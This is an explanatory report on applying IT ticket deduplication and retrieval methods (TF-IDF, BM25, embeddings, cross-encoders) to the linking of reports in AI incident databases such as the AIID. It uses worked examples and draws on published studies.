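# Using IT ticket deduplication and routing methods on AI incident reports

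## Service desk tickets and AI incident reports

An organisation's service desk receives requests for help with computers and software. A ticket is a record of one request or fault, submitted by a person or a monitoring system. One broken server can stop hundreds of people from working, so many tickets describe the same problem in different words. For about two decades, researchers and IT companies have built software to find these duplicates and send each ticket to the team that can solve the problem. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on this and related sorting work, the earliest from 2004.

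AI incident databases are younger and much smaller. They collect news articles, court filings and other public documents about harm that AI systems caused or nearly caused. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. A single accident can produce dozens of articles, and someone has to notice that they all describe the same event. This resembles the service desk's duplicate problem, so the service desk's methods might work here too.

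### The life of a ticket

In a hypothetical example, the disk on a company's mail server fills up early on a Monday, and the service desk receives three tickets within half an hour.

- Ticket A, from an employee through a web form: "Outlook stuck on 'Trying to connect' since I logged in. Restarted twice."
- Ticket B, which a desk agent typed during a phone call: "Customer invoices not arriving. Finance needs them out by noon."
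- Ticket C, from a monitoring system: "CRITICAL mail-02 volume E 100% full, 14,212 messages queued."

The tickets have the same cause but share almost no words. Only ticket C contains the word "mail" or mentions the disk. The two people described how the fault appeared to them.

Organisations handle tickets differently, but many follow some version of ITIL, a library of standards and good practice for IT services that the British government developed. *UFTR* (Han, Li and Sun, 2020) describes the workflow that ITIL recommends. A user creates a ticket, either directly or by contacting the help desk. The desk matches the ticket with an expert group, a unit of support staff who know a particular area. If that group solves the problem, it closes the ticket. Otherwise the ticket passes to one or more other groups until it reaches one that can close it, called the resolver group.

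Han and colleagues describe no separate search for duplicates. Zhao and colleagues put one near the start of their general model of triage (the sorting of incoming problems), before anyone decides how urgent a ticket is or who should get it. Searching this early makes sense because it can prevent repeated work. If the desk recognises A and B as duplicates of C, one group works on the problem and the agents can give both callers the same answer. If the desk misses the connection, ticket A probably goes to desktop support and ticket B to whoever looks after the invoicing software. Each group spends part of the morning ruling out its own product and then transfers the ticket, which may eventually reach the mail server group that already has ticket C.

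Han and colleagues analysed half a million archived tickets from a support organisation with thousands of expert groups. The first group solved more than half of the tickets. The number of groups per ticket roughly followed a power law, so a small share of tickets passed through many groups. To illustrate a transfer, they describe a ticket that goes first to the database group for an accounting product but is resolved by the database group for a process management product, because the dispatcher identified the right skill but the wrong product. Dispatchers also have little text to work from. The most common ticket length was around 50 terms, and most tickets had fewer than 100.

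In the invented case, the mail server group frees some disk space, checks that messages are moving again and closes the tickets, which then go into the archive. Every closed ticket includes the name of the group that solved it. Anyone training a classifier to route new tickets therefore has a large set of correct labels, which the desk produced through its ordinary work.

### The life of an AI incident report

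The second example is real. On 5 December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent, and the fumes made dozens of workers ill. This is Incident 2 in the AIID, and it has 17 reports. Each report is one source document, and most of these are news articles.

The articles differ on basic facts. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two of the headlines, one with 54 workers treated and the other with 24 workers sent to hospital. Both are right, because 24 people went to hospital and emergency services treated another 30 at the scene, according to other articles in the AI Incident Database's record. In a third version, which appears twice in the record with identical opening text, at least 17 employees were in hospital and a can "fell off a shelf". Its opening lines don't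 mention a machine, so a reader who had only those lines would have no reason to connect the accident with AI.

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database, whose *About* page invites people to submit an event when in doubt. In practice, most submissions come from a few people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports a total of 5,866 submissions as of April 2026. The database's leaderboard credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 contributions, more than half of that total. On a service desk, by contrast, the person who writes the ticket is often the person with the problem.

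The submitter enters the document's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and marks the document as describing either an incident or an issue. An AI issue is a hazard or concern about an AI system where no harmful event has yet occurred. The submitter can also propose a date for the event and the ID number of an existing incident.

Then an editor searches for an existing record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check incident summaries, pages for companies and other entities, system names, alternate spellings, court case names, locations and distinctive phrases. For the warehouse accident, an editor might try "Amazon", "Robbinsville", "bear spray" and "bear repellant", since the spelling also varies between articles.

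The search can end in several ways:

- If the article is about an event that the database already has, the editor attaches it to that incident. This holds even when the article brings new victims, corrected figures or a later lawsuit. One of the 17 warehouse reports is about the federal workplace safety regulator's investigation, and it belongs there.
- If the event is new and qualifies, the article gets a new incident ID. A second can punctured by the same kind of machine in another warehouse would need its own record, possibly as a variant, the database's term for a distinct incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harms.
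- If the editor cannot tell, Atherton and McGregor's instruction is not to guess. The editor keeps the report and asks for editorial review.

A new incident must also pass two tests. First, it must be a specific event involving harm or near harm that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. Second, the AI system must have made a difference, which editors judge by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A document that fails the first test may still be added as an issue. For an event that passes both, the editor writes a cautious title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, then fills in the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved.

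Editors do the linking by hand, and Russo and colleagues see this as a bottleneck as the number of reports grows. They also worry that different editors will judge similar cases differently. The *About* page lists only two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor.

After that, the record stays open, and editors may add new articles, court rulings or company responses years later. A closed ticket includes the name of the group that solved the problem, but an incident record has no equivalent of closure because nobody in the process has the job of fixing the machine. It may not even be clear whose job that would be. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) went back to the sources for the warehouse accident to code who deployed the machine and who provided it. They entered Amazon as the deployer and "unknown" as the provider, because eight years on, neither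 the record nor its sources include the name of the machine's maker.

### How large the databases are, and what they miss

In March 2026 the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). It has grown quickly since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident IDs from May to July, the last of which was 1618. By mid-November the highest ID on the AIID home page was 1828. The highest ID is not an exact count of incidents, because merging one record into another leaves a gap in the numbering.

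These figures are small compared with those in software maintenance. According to Zhao and colleagues, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, receives around 300 bug reports a day. At that rate, Mozilla would receive as many reports in under three weeks as the AIID had gathered in total up to March. A method that needs tens of thousands of labelled examples may work well on tickets but have too few AI incident reports to learn from.

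Two other public collections come up often:

- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies on software that scans the world's news and groups articles about the same event; on 2 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) contained about 19,533 incidents and hazards.
- AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is an independent public-interest repository whose editors, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes, pick and describe cases by hand.

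A separate current total for AIAAIC is hard to find. In September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIAAIC with the AIID and, after merging duplicates, counted 2,872 incidents since 2016. The AIID had only reached ID 1618 by the end of July, so more than a thousand of those incidents probably came from AIAAIC alone. The researchers then added AIM, leaving out its hazards and anything without real AI involvement, and counted 9,001 incidents across all three databases after removing the overlap. AIM's headline figure is a poor guide to the number of separate harmful events in the public record, partly because more than a third of its entries in April were hazards.

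Many reports also stay private. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that people often send bug reports directly to the company that deployed a system, and that AI providers run automated filters and log reviews to catch failures. It cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The reports that companies receive are probably much closer to service desk tickets than newspaper articles are, because they come from users and monitors and the company can often change the system. Outsiders cannot easily study private reports, so most of the available evidence on AI incidents comes from the public databases.

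### Three meanings of "incident"

IT service management and cloud engineering use the word "incident" differently. Han and colleagues define an incident in IT service management as an event that prevents a user from performing a task. The cause can be a system fault, a missing access right, or a user who does not know how something works. Cloud engineering focuses more on the state of the service. Zhao and colleagues describe alerts from monitoring systems as direct triggers for incidents, so engineers can already be working on an incident before any customer has noticed a problem.

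AI incident databases require harm, or something close to it, but no particular failure, whereas a service incident needs only a failure or an obstacle. Atherton and McGregor say explicitly that an outage is not ordinarily an AI incident, however many people complain, unless it has a documented and serious effect such as interrupting emergency care. If the full disk had taken down an AI chatbot instead of the mail server, the AIID would still normally leave the outage out. A fraudster's deepfake, however, can be an AI incident even though the software that made it worked as its designers intended.

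The AI databases also differ in what they count as an incident. The AIID includes near harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of definitions shows that AIAAIC also includes potential harm, but only for events that have become public, and that the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" is narrower than any of these. A robot arm that just misses a worker could therefore be an incident in one database and a hazard in another, which matters when matching records between them.

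The usage here is as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | A record of one request or fault that a person or monitoring system submits to a service desk | Tickets A, B and C |
| Service incident | The outage or fault in an IT service that may lie behind many tickets | The full disk on the mail server |
| Report | One source document that describes an AI failure or harm | Any of the 17 warehouse documents |
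| AI incident | An alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, with one record and one or more reports | The warehouse accident |
| AI issue | A hazard or concern about an AI system without a harmful event behind it so far | A warning, before any accident, that warehouse robots could puncture spray cans |

Tickets relate to a service incident roughly as reports relate to an AI incident. Several people describe the same event, and their accounts can differ on the numbers and even the apparent cause. Software that can group tickets about the same incident might also be able to recognize that an article about a can falling off a shelf describes the same event as articles about a robot. But a service desk has short texts, a large archive of solved cases and a team to fix the fault, and an AI incident database has none of these. The question is which parts of the ticket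 pipeline still work without them.

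## What makes two reports duplicates

Service desks, software developers and incident editors all talk about duplicates, but they don't all mean the same thing. The word can cover four relations between two records:

- Same document: the records are copies of one text. An employee clicks "submit" twice, or several newspapers print one news agency story and a database receives each copy.
- Same-event match: the records describe one occurrence. Tickets A, B and C all come from one full disk, and all 17 warehouse reports come from one punctured can.
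- Same-fault match: the records describe separate occurrences with one underlying cause. Suppose the disk fills up again a month later because the job that deletes old log files is still broken. The new tickets belong to a new outage but an old fault.
- Likeness of topic: the records are about the same sort of thing and nothing more. An employee with an expired password might also write that Outlook is stuck on "Trying to connect".

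The password ticket is hard for software to handle because it shares most of its words with ticket A but is unrelated to it. Ticket C describes the same event as ticket A in almost entirely different words.

Copies of one document are the easiest duplicates to agree on, but they still distort counts. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to remove tracking codes from web addresses, which also makes it easier to notice when two links lead to the same article. They advise against basing a record on rewrites that add no original reporting. Some copies probably get in anyway. Two of the 17 reports on the warehouse accident open with identical text, so there may be fewer than 17 independent accounts of it.

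### What service desks, cloud providers and bug trackers look for

A service desk mainly wants to match reports of the same event, because it has to restore the service once and tell everyone affected. It tracks the cause separately. The training company Global Knowledge explains that ITIL 4 uses the word "problem" for something that has caused, or could cause, at least one incident. The two disk failures would be two incidents caused by one problem, the broken clean-up job.

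The distinction affects what staff do next. VCCS's *TDX*, a help page for Virginia's community colleges, describes an incident as something to resolve immediately, with a workaround if necessary, while a problem can take longer. According to Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary*, staff don't usually know the cause when they create a problem record. Once they have documented the cause and a workaround, the problem becomes a "known error". A service desk can therefore link two outages that it suspects share a cause and confirm the link later. VCCS notes that staff often use "incident" and "problem" interchangeably, and sometimes use "issue" for the same thing. "Issue" has a different meaning in the AIID.

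Some software separates events by checking which tickets are still open. *TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for support tickets on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform. When a ticket looks serious enough to pass on to engineers or managers, the system compares it with open tickets it has already passed on, so that nobody receives the same issue twice. If an old fault causes a new outage after the earlier ticket has closed, the engineers get a new alert, which they need because the service has to be restored again.

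Cloud support teams also look for reports of the same event, but customers may see only a distant effect of it. *Incident-aware Duplicate Ticket Aggregation for Cloud Systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) counts tickets as duplicates if one incident caused them, even when the symptoms differ. Its example is a July 2021 failure in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A disk management service had a full request queue and rejected a large share of incoming requests, which disrupted three other services that rely on it. The support team received about four times as many tickets as usual and assigned twice as many engineers. One customer complained that a server had not started on time, another could not open a cluster on the data platform Databricks, and a third had a stuck upgrade. These complaints would seem unrelated to someone who had only the text of the tickets.

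Engineers also link outages that are not duplicates. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) describes a method for linking incidents across thousands of services using a map of their dependencies. According to the paper, these links are more abstract and depend more on context than the links between duplicate bug reports.

In bug trackers, where developers record software defects, reports are duplicates if they refer to the same defect, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. One correction to the code can resolve all of them, however many users ran into the defect or when. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) takes up an older distinction between reports of the same failure and reports of different failures with the same underlying fault. Even people find the second kind hard to match. In one pair from the database software HBase, one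 report concerned a component called MetaTableAccessor and the other a component called CatalogAccessor. Zhang and colleagues thought that even developers with some experience of the project might not recognise these as duplicates.

Developers don't agree on how alike two bugs must be to count as duplicates. Mozilla's written rule is that the problems must be exactly the same. Two bugs that share a root cause but turn out to be different should be linked, with one marked as depending on the other. Practice can be looser. In an old entry in Mozilla's tracker, a developer closed a bug as a duplicate although its symptoms were "not exactly the same", because fixing one would also fix the other. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that AI coding agents find, uses a stricter test. Its instructions to the AI model that removes duplicates say that two records must describe the same flaw, even if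 a single fix could resolve both.

Without such a limit, a fault can be defined broadly enough to include almost anything. In Microsoft's *Resolving Resolutions*, a blog post for developers, a reader complains about colleagues who closed 15 bugs as duplicates because all of them involved nested classes, a programming language feature. The reader wrote that, at that rate, the team might as well have one giant bug called "compiler not coded fully". The same mistake is easy to make with AI incidents. "Language models make things up" could be named as the fault behind thousands of court filings, medical answers and news summaries, but that would give nobody anything specific to fix.

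### The rules of the AI Incident Database

The AIID identifies incidents by harm, which changes what counts as one event. Engineers treat a cloud service failure that affects a thousand customers at once as one incident. But if a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people on different days and they are harmed, there could be a thousand AI incidents.

Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide groups all reports of a single event under one incident, as with the 17 warehouse reports. A separate event can be a variant of a known incident if it passes all three parts of the variant test: system, causes and harms. If editors don't know the system in one of the events, or if the mechanism differs substantially, Atherton and McGregor consider it safer to record the two events as related incidents. For example, if a machine in another warehouse also punctured a can, the causes and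 harms would look alike, but an editor might be unable to establish that the system was the same because the first machine's maker is unknown.

Variants are similar to same-fault matches, but the two categories are not identical. A fault in a car's camera software might make one car brake for no reason and another drive into a parked lorry. The two incidents have the same cause, but an editor could reasonably decide that their mechanisms or harms differ too much for them to be variants. Conversely, two crashes that look alike from outside may come from different defects. Some variants may involve no fault at all. When fraudsters repeatedly use one voice-cloning product in the same kind of scam, the product may be working as its developer intended.

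Related incidents have a meaningful connection, such as a shared actor, mechanism, lawsuit or official response. Atherton and McGregor warn that this connection does not prove a common cause. Calling incidents "similar" is only a researcher's informal observation that they share a topic, and the guide deliberately does not record it as a relationship in the database.

An incident can be part of a larger one. A coordinated disinformation campaign may be one incident if the sources present it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. One deepfake from that campaign may also deserve its own record if, for example, it has a separate victim, date or consequence that people would want to look up. Editors then keep both records and link them as related, but they should not create a record for every post or image.

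The AIID has records of both campaigns and single events. Incident 602 is about Russia's use of AI in campaigns to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and Incident 755 is about a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, in a Russian disinformation campaign. Under the guide's rule, one report may support both a campaign record and a record of a single event within it. Deduplication software could easily mistake two such records for duplicates because they may share names, dates and even a source document, but an editor should not merge them. Anyone adding up harms also has to avoid counting the smaller event twice.

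### Why the database introduced variants

The AIID opened to the public in November 2020 without variants. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed them two years later, when the database had more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports.

McGregor and colleagues worried mainly about editors' time. They discussed the facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but editors had not accepted them as incidents because they knew of no case in which a system had misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues then asked what would happen if people reported every misidentification. Each one would be a separate event, and each new incident takes an editor's time and leads to further investigation and classification, so a stream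 of near-identical cases would soon overwhelm the staff. If editors ignored the repeats, though, the database would no longer cover everything that had happened.

Variants were a compromise that would give each misidentification its own entry under an incident that editors had already investigated. McGregor and colleagues proposed identifiers made up of a namespace for the database, an incident number and a variant number, so the first variant of the warehouse accident would be AIID:2.1. Their definition required the "same" causative factors, while the 2026 guide requires only substantially similar ones. The looser standard is easier to apply when editors have no access to the system.

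Generative AI made the matter more urgent. The paper gives GPT-3, a text generator, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as examples of models that could produce thousands of unreported incidents with the same causes and similar harms. In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues added that a large collection of variants would show which inputs lead a system to cause harm, and that developers could use those inputs to test later systems.

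They also expected the growth in incidents to "soon become vertical" as companies released generative models. The database had slightly over 400 incidents at the time. By mid-November 2026 its highest ID was about four and a half times that, which is fast growth but far from vertical. The highest ID is a poor measure of how often AI systems cause harm, because most repeated failures probably never reach a journalist and a variant doesn't need a new incident number.

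### Events without clear edges

To apply any of these rules, an editor must be able to tell where one event stops and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where this is difficult, drawing on more than 750 incidents.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which eventually brought down the government, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harmful parts of the algorithm came into use. An end date is just as hard to choose, because the accusations left families with severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between treating all of this as one event and treating the harm to each family as its own incident. The AIID lists the scandal as Incident 101. The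 2026 guide now dates an ongoing episode from the day harm first occurred, but that rule doesn't determine how many incidents there were.

A policy researcher might prefer a single record because every case involved the same algorithm and the same official response, but a lawyer for one family would want a separate record for that family's case.

Other systems cause many distinct events that look the same in reports. The AIID has several entries for crashes involving Tesla cars, and some clearly differ. In Incident 434, sudden braking allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel, while in Incident 145 the Autopilot system mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light. Often, though, reports lack the technical details to distinguish crashes, and investigators discuss them as a group. Incident 711 is about a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. An editor who has only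 a source like this can't tell which crashes share a fault, and may not be able to tell the crashes apart.

Paeth and colleagues point out that even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people when an application has millions of monthly users. If ten million people use a chatbot and one in ten thousand receives a harmful false answer, that is a thousand people. The guide's harm test excludes many such cases, because a false answer that nobody relies on is not normally an incident. Court filings with invented citations often pass the test. Two such filings by lawyers in different cities are separate events, and they might be variants if both lawyers used the same tool. But lawyers don't always disclose the tool, and Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess.

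### Fourteen reports, five incidents, perhaps one fault

Which reports count as duplicates depends on the relation chosen, as an invented example shows. In January, a car with a driver-assistance system hits and kills a cyclist, and ten news outlets each publish a report. From February to May, cars with the same system have one more crash a month. None of these crashes is fatal, and each gets one report in a local paper. There are now 14 reports of 5 incidents. A single fault may have caused all five, but only an engineering investigation could confirm that.

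| What the reader does | Count | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every report as a crash | 14 | Ten of 14 crashes were fatal, and the danger had mostly passed by February |
| Treats the shared fault as one crash | 1 | The cyclist's death was an isolated accident |
| Assumes that every crash has its own fault | 5 | The manufacturer has five defects to repair |

In fact, one of the five crashes was fatal, and the crashes continued at a steady rate of one a month. A reader who matched reports by topic could make a bigger mistake by also counting crashes of another manufacturer's cars. Even the correct count of five doesn't show how dangerous the system is, because that depends on how far the cars drove. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as distance driven.

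A matching program's score also depends on which relation defines a duplicate. Fourteen reports form 91 possible pairs. The ten reports of the January crash form 45 of these, which are the only same-event matches. If all five crashes have the same fault, all 91 pairs are same-fault matches. A program that proposes all 91 pairs then scores perfectly on faults, but its precision on events (the share of proposed matches that are correct) is only 49%. A program that proposes only the 45 same-event pairs scores perfectly on events, but its recall on faults (the share of true matches it finds) is also 49%. A program's score on a bug tracker therefore can't predict how well it would group news articles by event.

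The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), faces this counting problem in practice. It requires companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance. NHTSA's *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that one crash may have multiple reports. A company's update keeps the same report ID and gets a new version number, while a "Same Incident ID" connects reports that different companies file about one crash. No comparable field identifies crashes that share a fault. The software version might help, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential.

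These identifiers can miss duplicates, and NHTSA cautions that its charts may count a crash twice when the reports contain too little information to match them. According to a 2026 Federal Register notice, the agency has since tried to prevent duplicates by no longer requiring multiple companies to report the same crash unless they have different information about it.

### Does merging hide repeated harm?

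One objection to merging reports is that it hides repeated harm. If editors put the four later crashes under the January one, a system that crashed five times might look like it crashed only once, which would probably suit the company involved.

The objection has little force against merging reports of the same event. Treating ten articles about one cyclist's death as separate incidents would exaggerate the harm. Merging also need not destroy information. Google's *Mark a Duplicate Issue* explains that an issue marked as a duplicate in Google's issue tracker counts as closed but stays on a list under the main issue, and that users can undo the decision.

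Merging by fault is riskier, and the AIID addresses the risk by recording each later crash as a variant, a distinct event with its own entry. A reader who knew to include variants could still count five crashes, but one who counted only incident numbers would find one. In McGregor and colleagues' checkpoint example, the second reader would count one incident whether the system had misidentified two people or two thousand. Any published total should therefore give the number of variants next to the number of incidents.

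Atherton and McGregor partly address this danger. Editors may create a full incident instead of a variant when combining events would obscure different actors, places or official responses, or an event's historical significance. In the invented example, a crash that led a city to ban the system would be a good candidate for a full incident. But the exception depends on an editor noticing the difference, which is hard when the only report of a crash is a short article in a local paper.

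## Ranking past records by text similarity

Software that looks for duplicates usually leaves a person to decide whether two records match. It uses the new text as a search query, scores every stored record by its similarity to that text, and lists the few highest-scoring ones. AI incident editors do something similar by hand when they search for "Robbinsville" or "bear repellent". A ranking program uses the whole article as the query, so editors don't have to guess which words the earlier record contains.

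Programs differ mainly in how they measure similarity. Three tickets from the mail outage example illustrate the main methods:

- Ticket A is new: "Outlook stuck on 'Trying to connect' since I logged in. Restarted twice."
- Ticket C is already in the archive and is the correct match: "CRITICAL mail-02 volume E 100% full, 14,212 messages queued."
- Ticket P is also in the archive and comes from the employee with the expired password: "Outlook stuck on 'Trying to connect' after my password expired." It has nothing to do with the outage.

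### Counting shared words

The oldest methods count the words that two texts share. Almost every ticket contains "the" and very few contain "mail-02", so these methods give rare words more weight. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, calculates the weight of a word in a ticket like this:

weight = tf × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the ticket, N is the number of tickets in the archive, and df is the number of tickets that contain the word.

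Suppose the archive has 10,000 tickets. "Outlook", "connect", "logged" and "password" each appear in 1,000 of them, so with logarithms to base 10 each has a weight of 1. "Stuck", "trying", "restarted", "twice" and "expired" each appear in 100, which gives them a weight of 2. The program drops very common words such as "on" and "my". A ticket is now a list of weights, with a zero for every word it doesn't contain. Cosine similarity compares two such lists:

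cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching weights) / (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Tickets A and P share "Outlook", "connect", "stuck" and "trying", so the top of the fraction is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. The lengths are √19 for A and √15 for P, which makes the similarity 10 / 16.9, or about 0.59. Tickets A and C share no words, so their similarity is 0.

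BM25 is a refinement of the same idea. It adds up a score for each query word that the stored record contains:

score = sum of [ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / average L)) ]

IDF is the rarity weight (BM25 normally uses a slightly different formula for it), f is the number of times the word occurs in the stored record, and L is the record's length. Pereira, Pizzio and Bonho (2025), in *Comparison of Information Retrieval Techniques Applied to IT Support Tickets*, used a software library's default settings, k = 1.5 and b = 0.75. With these settings, a word that occurs three times in a record of average length counts only 1.67 times as much as a word that occurs once, so repeating "Outlook" adds little to a ticket's score. Long records lose points because they contain more words that could match by chance. With the weights above, ticket P scores 6 at average length and about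 4.1 at twice that length, and ticket C still scores 0.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, usually several hundred. In a toy example with two numbers per ticket, a general-purpose model might give (3, 4) for A, (4, 3) for P and (5, 0) for C. The cosine similarity is then 24 / 25 = 0.96 for A and P, and 15 / 25 = 0.60 for A and C. Ticket C now scores above zero because the model was trained on general text, which often connects Outlook with mail. The password ticket still ranks first because it describes the same symptom as A.

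To change the order, a developer can train the model on tickets that the service desk has already linked. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu (2026), in *TeleDoCTR*, describe a common way to do this for telecom tickets. For each ticket, the training program takes one correct partner and many wrong ones and calculates

share = e^(s/t) / (e^(s/t) + sum of e^(w/t) over all wrong partners)

where s is the cosine similarity to the correct partner, w is the similarity to a wrong one, and t is a constant (0.1 in their system) that magnifies the differences. A perfect model would have a share close to 1. In the toy example, with C as the correct partner and P as the only wrong one, the share is about 3%. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce −log(share). If it ends with the two similarities swapped, the share is 97%. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu work with batches of 1,024 pairs, so each correct partner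 competes with 1,023 wrong ones.

| Method | A and P (unrelated) | A and C (same outage) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with cosine similarity | 0.59 | 0 |
| BM25 | 6 | 0 |
| Embeddings, general model | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Embeddings, after successful training | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The embedding figures are made up, and training doesn't always work this well. Training can only work if the archive has enough links between Outlook complaints and mail server alerts.

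### Comparing both texts at once

An embedding model processes each text separately, so it compresses ticket A without information about ticket C. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and produces a single score for the pair, so it can match "Outlook" and "connect" in one ticket with "mail-02" and "messages queued" in the other. Researchers tried similar designs on bug reports before large language models became common. Zhang and colleagues describe one, SABD, that exchanges information between two reports before turning either into a fixed-size list of numbers.

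The drawback of a cross-encoder is that it has to run 10,000 times to compare a new ticket with 10,000 stored ones. With embeddings, a program can calculate those of the stored tickets once and keep them, so each new ticket needs only one run of the model and 10,000 quick comparisons.

Many systems therefore use a fast search to make a shortlist and a slower model to reorder it. *ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Nokia Bell Labs that uses embeddings to pick up to 80 candidates from about 130,000 past tickets. A large language model scores these in four batches of 20 and keeps the best five from each batch, then rescores those 20 and returns at most five. The paper evaluates the fault analyses that the whole system writes but doesn't score the search separately, so it is hard to tell how much the second stage adds.

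### Measuring a ranking

Accuracy@K is the share of queries whose correct match appears among the first K results. Bug report researchers usually call it Recall@K or Recall Rate@K. Suppose a program ranks past records for four new reports, and the correct record ranks first for one report, second for another, fifth for the third and outside the top ten for the fourth. Accuracy@1 is then 25%, Accuracy@3 is 50% and Accuracy@10 is 75%.

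Two other measures give more credit for higher positions. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the position, so the four reports score (1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 0) / 4 = 0.425. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) reduces the credit more slowly. With one correct record per query, it averages 1 / log₂(position + 1), or about 0.50 here. Accuracy@3 is probably the most useful measure for an editor who always looks at three suggestions, because it hardly matters whether the right incident is first or third.

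All these measures assume that a correct match exists. Zhang and colleagues, for example, divide by the number of true duplicates in the test data and leave out every bug report that has none. A program can therefore score well even if it cannot recognise a new problem.

### Older tools and newer benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues describe how research on duplicate bug reports began with word statistics such as TF-IDF and later moved to language models such as BERT. Companies were slower to adopt the newer methods. In *Data-Driven Application Maintenance* (2018), Misra, Sengupta and colleagues tested an ordinary text search engine on about 26,000 tickets from one of Accenture's retail clients. Support specialists wrote 59 queries based on recent tickets and judged 67% of the top five results to be relevant. Another client was trying out a tool that needed labelled training pairs, but it did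 only 5% better on the top 20 results. Misra and colleagues didn't think this gain justified asking experienced staff to label the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues gave a more general reason for caution in 2022. Many earlier studies had tested their programs on one collection of Bugzilla reports, none newer than January 2014. Bugzilla is one of several popular bug trackers. When they tested three leading tools on old and recent data, performance differed significantly between the two in all but one case. Performance also varied by bug tracker.

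They then built a new benchmark from bug reports of 2018 to 2020, covering six projects and three trackers. They trained the tools on the first two years and tested how well they found duplicates in the third. An older tool called REP, which combines a version of BM25 with fields such as product and component, did best on most projects. On average, its Recall Rate@10 was 22.3% higher than that of SABD, the strongest of the four deep learning tools. Mozilla's built-in search, which only looks for the words of the title, beat two of the deep learning tools on every project.

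Even the best tools put the right bug report among the first five in only 40% to 60% of cases. SABD roughly matched or beat REP on the two largest projects, Mozilla and VS Code, which had thousands of duplicate pairs to learn from. On projects with only a few hundred pairs, REP was clearly better. The AIID is small by these standards, so BM25 might do well there too.

The text mattered more than the other fields. On bug reports for Eclipse, a programming tool, REP's Recall Rate@10 was 0.721 with all fields included. It fell to 0.573 without the descriptions and to 0.613 without the one-line summaries, but only to 0.698 without the product field.

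### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly favour embeddings, but by very different margins. Pereira and colleagues compared eleven methods on IT support tickets. Three analysts each arranged 100 tickets on a virtual board, placing similar ones close together, and the five nearest to each ticket counted as its correct matches. A multilingual embedding model's five suggestions included at least one correct match for 78.7% of tickets, compared with 69.0% for TF-IDF, 59.0% for BM25 and 26.0% for random choice. Of all the embedding model's suggestions, only 35.1% were correct.

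About a third of these tickets were in languages other than English, which probably helped the multilingual model. The model took roughly ten times as long as TF-IDF, but still well under a tenth of a second per ticket on a laptop. Further training on about 20,000 of the company's tickets did not improve it, perhaps because nobody had labelled which of those tickets were alike.

Training helped much more in Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu's study. They searched 130,781 telecom tickets for one with the same fault analysis as the new ticket, which is closer to a same-fault match than a same-event match. BM25 ranked the right ticket in its top ten in 11.3% of cases. One embedding model they trained on linked tickets reached 40.0%, and a combination of six reached 46.1%.

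Before training, the same embedding model had a Recall@1000 of 0.8%, about what one would get by picking 1,000 tickets at random. Pereira and colleagues also used this model without extra training, and it found at least one similar IT ticket in 74.3% of cases. Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu attribute their low score to telecom's specialised vocabulary. Their tickets are also long, follow templates and include extracts from system logs, which may have contributed. News articles about AI incidents use much more ordinary language, so a general model should have less trouble with them.

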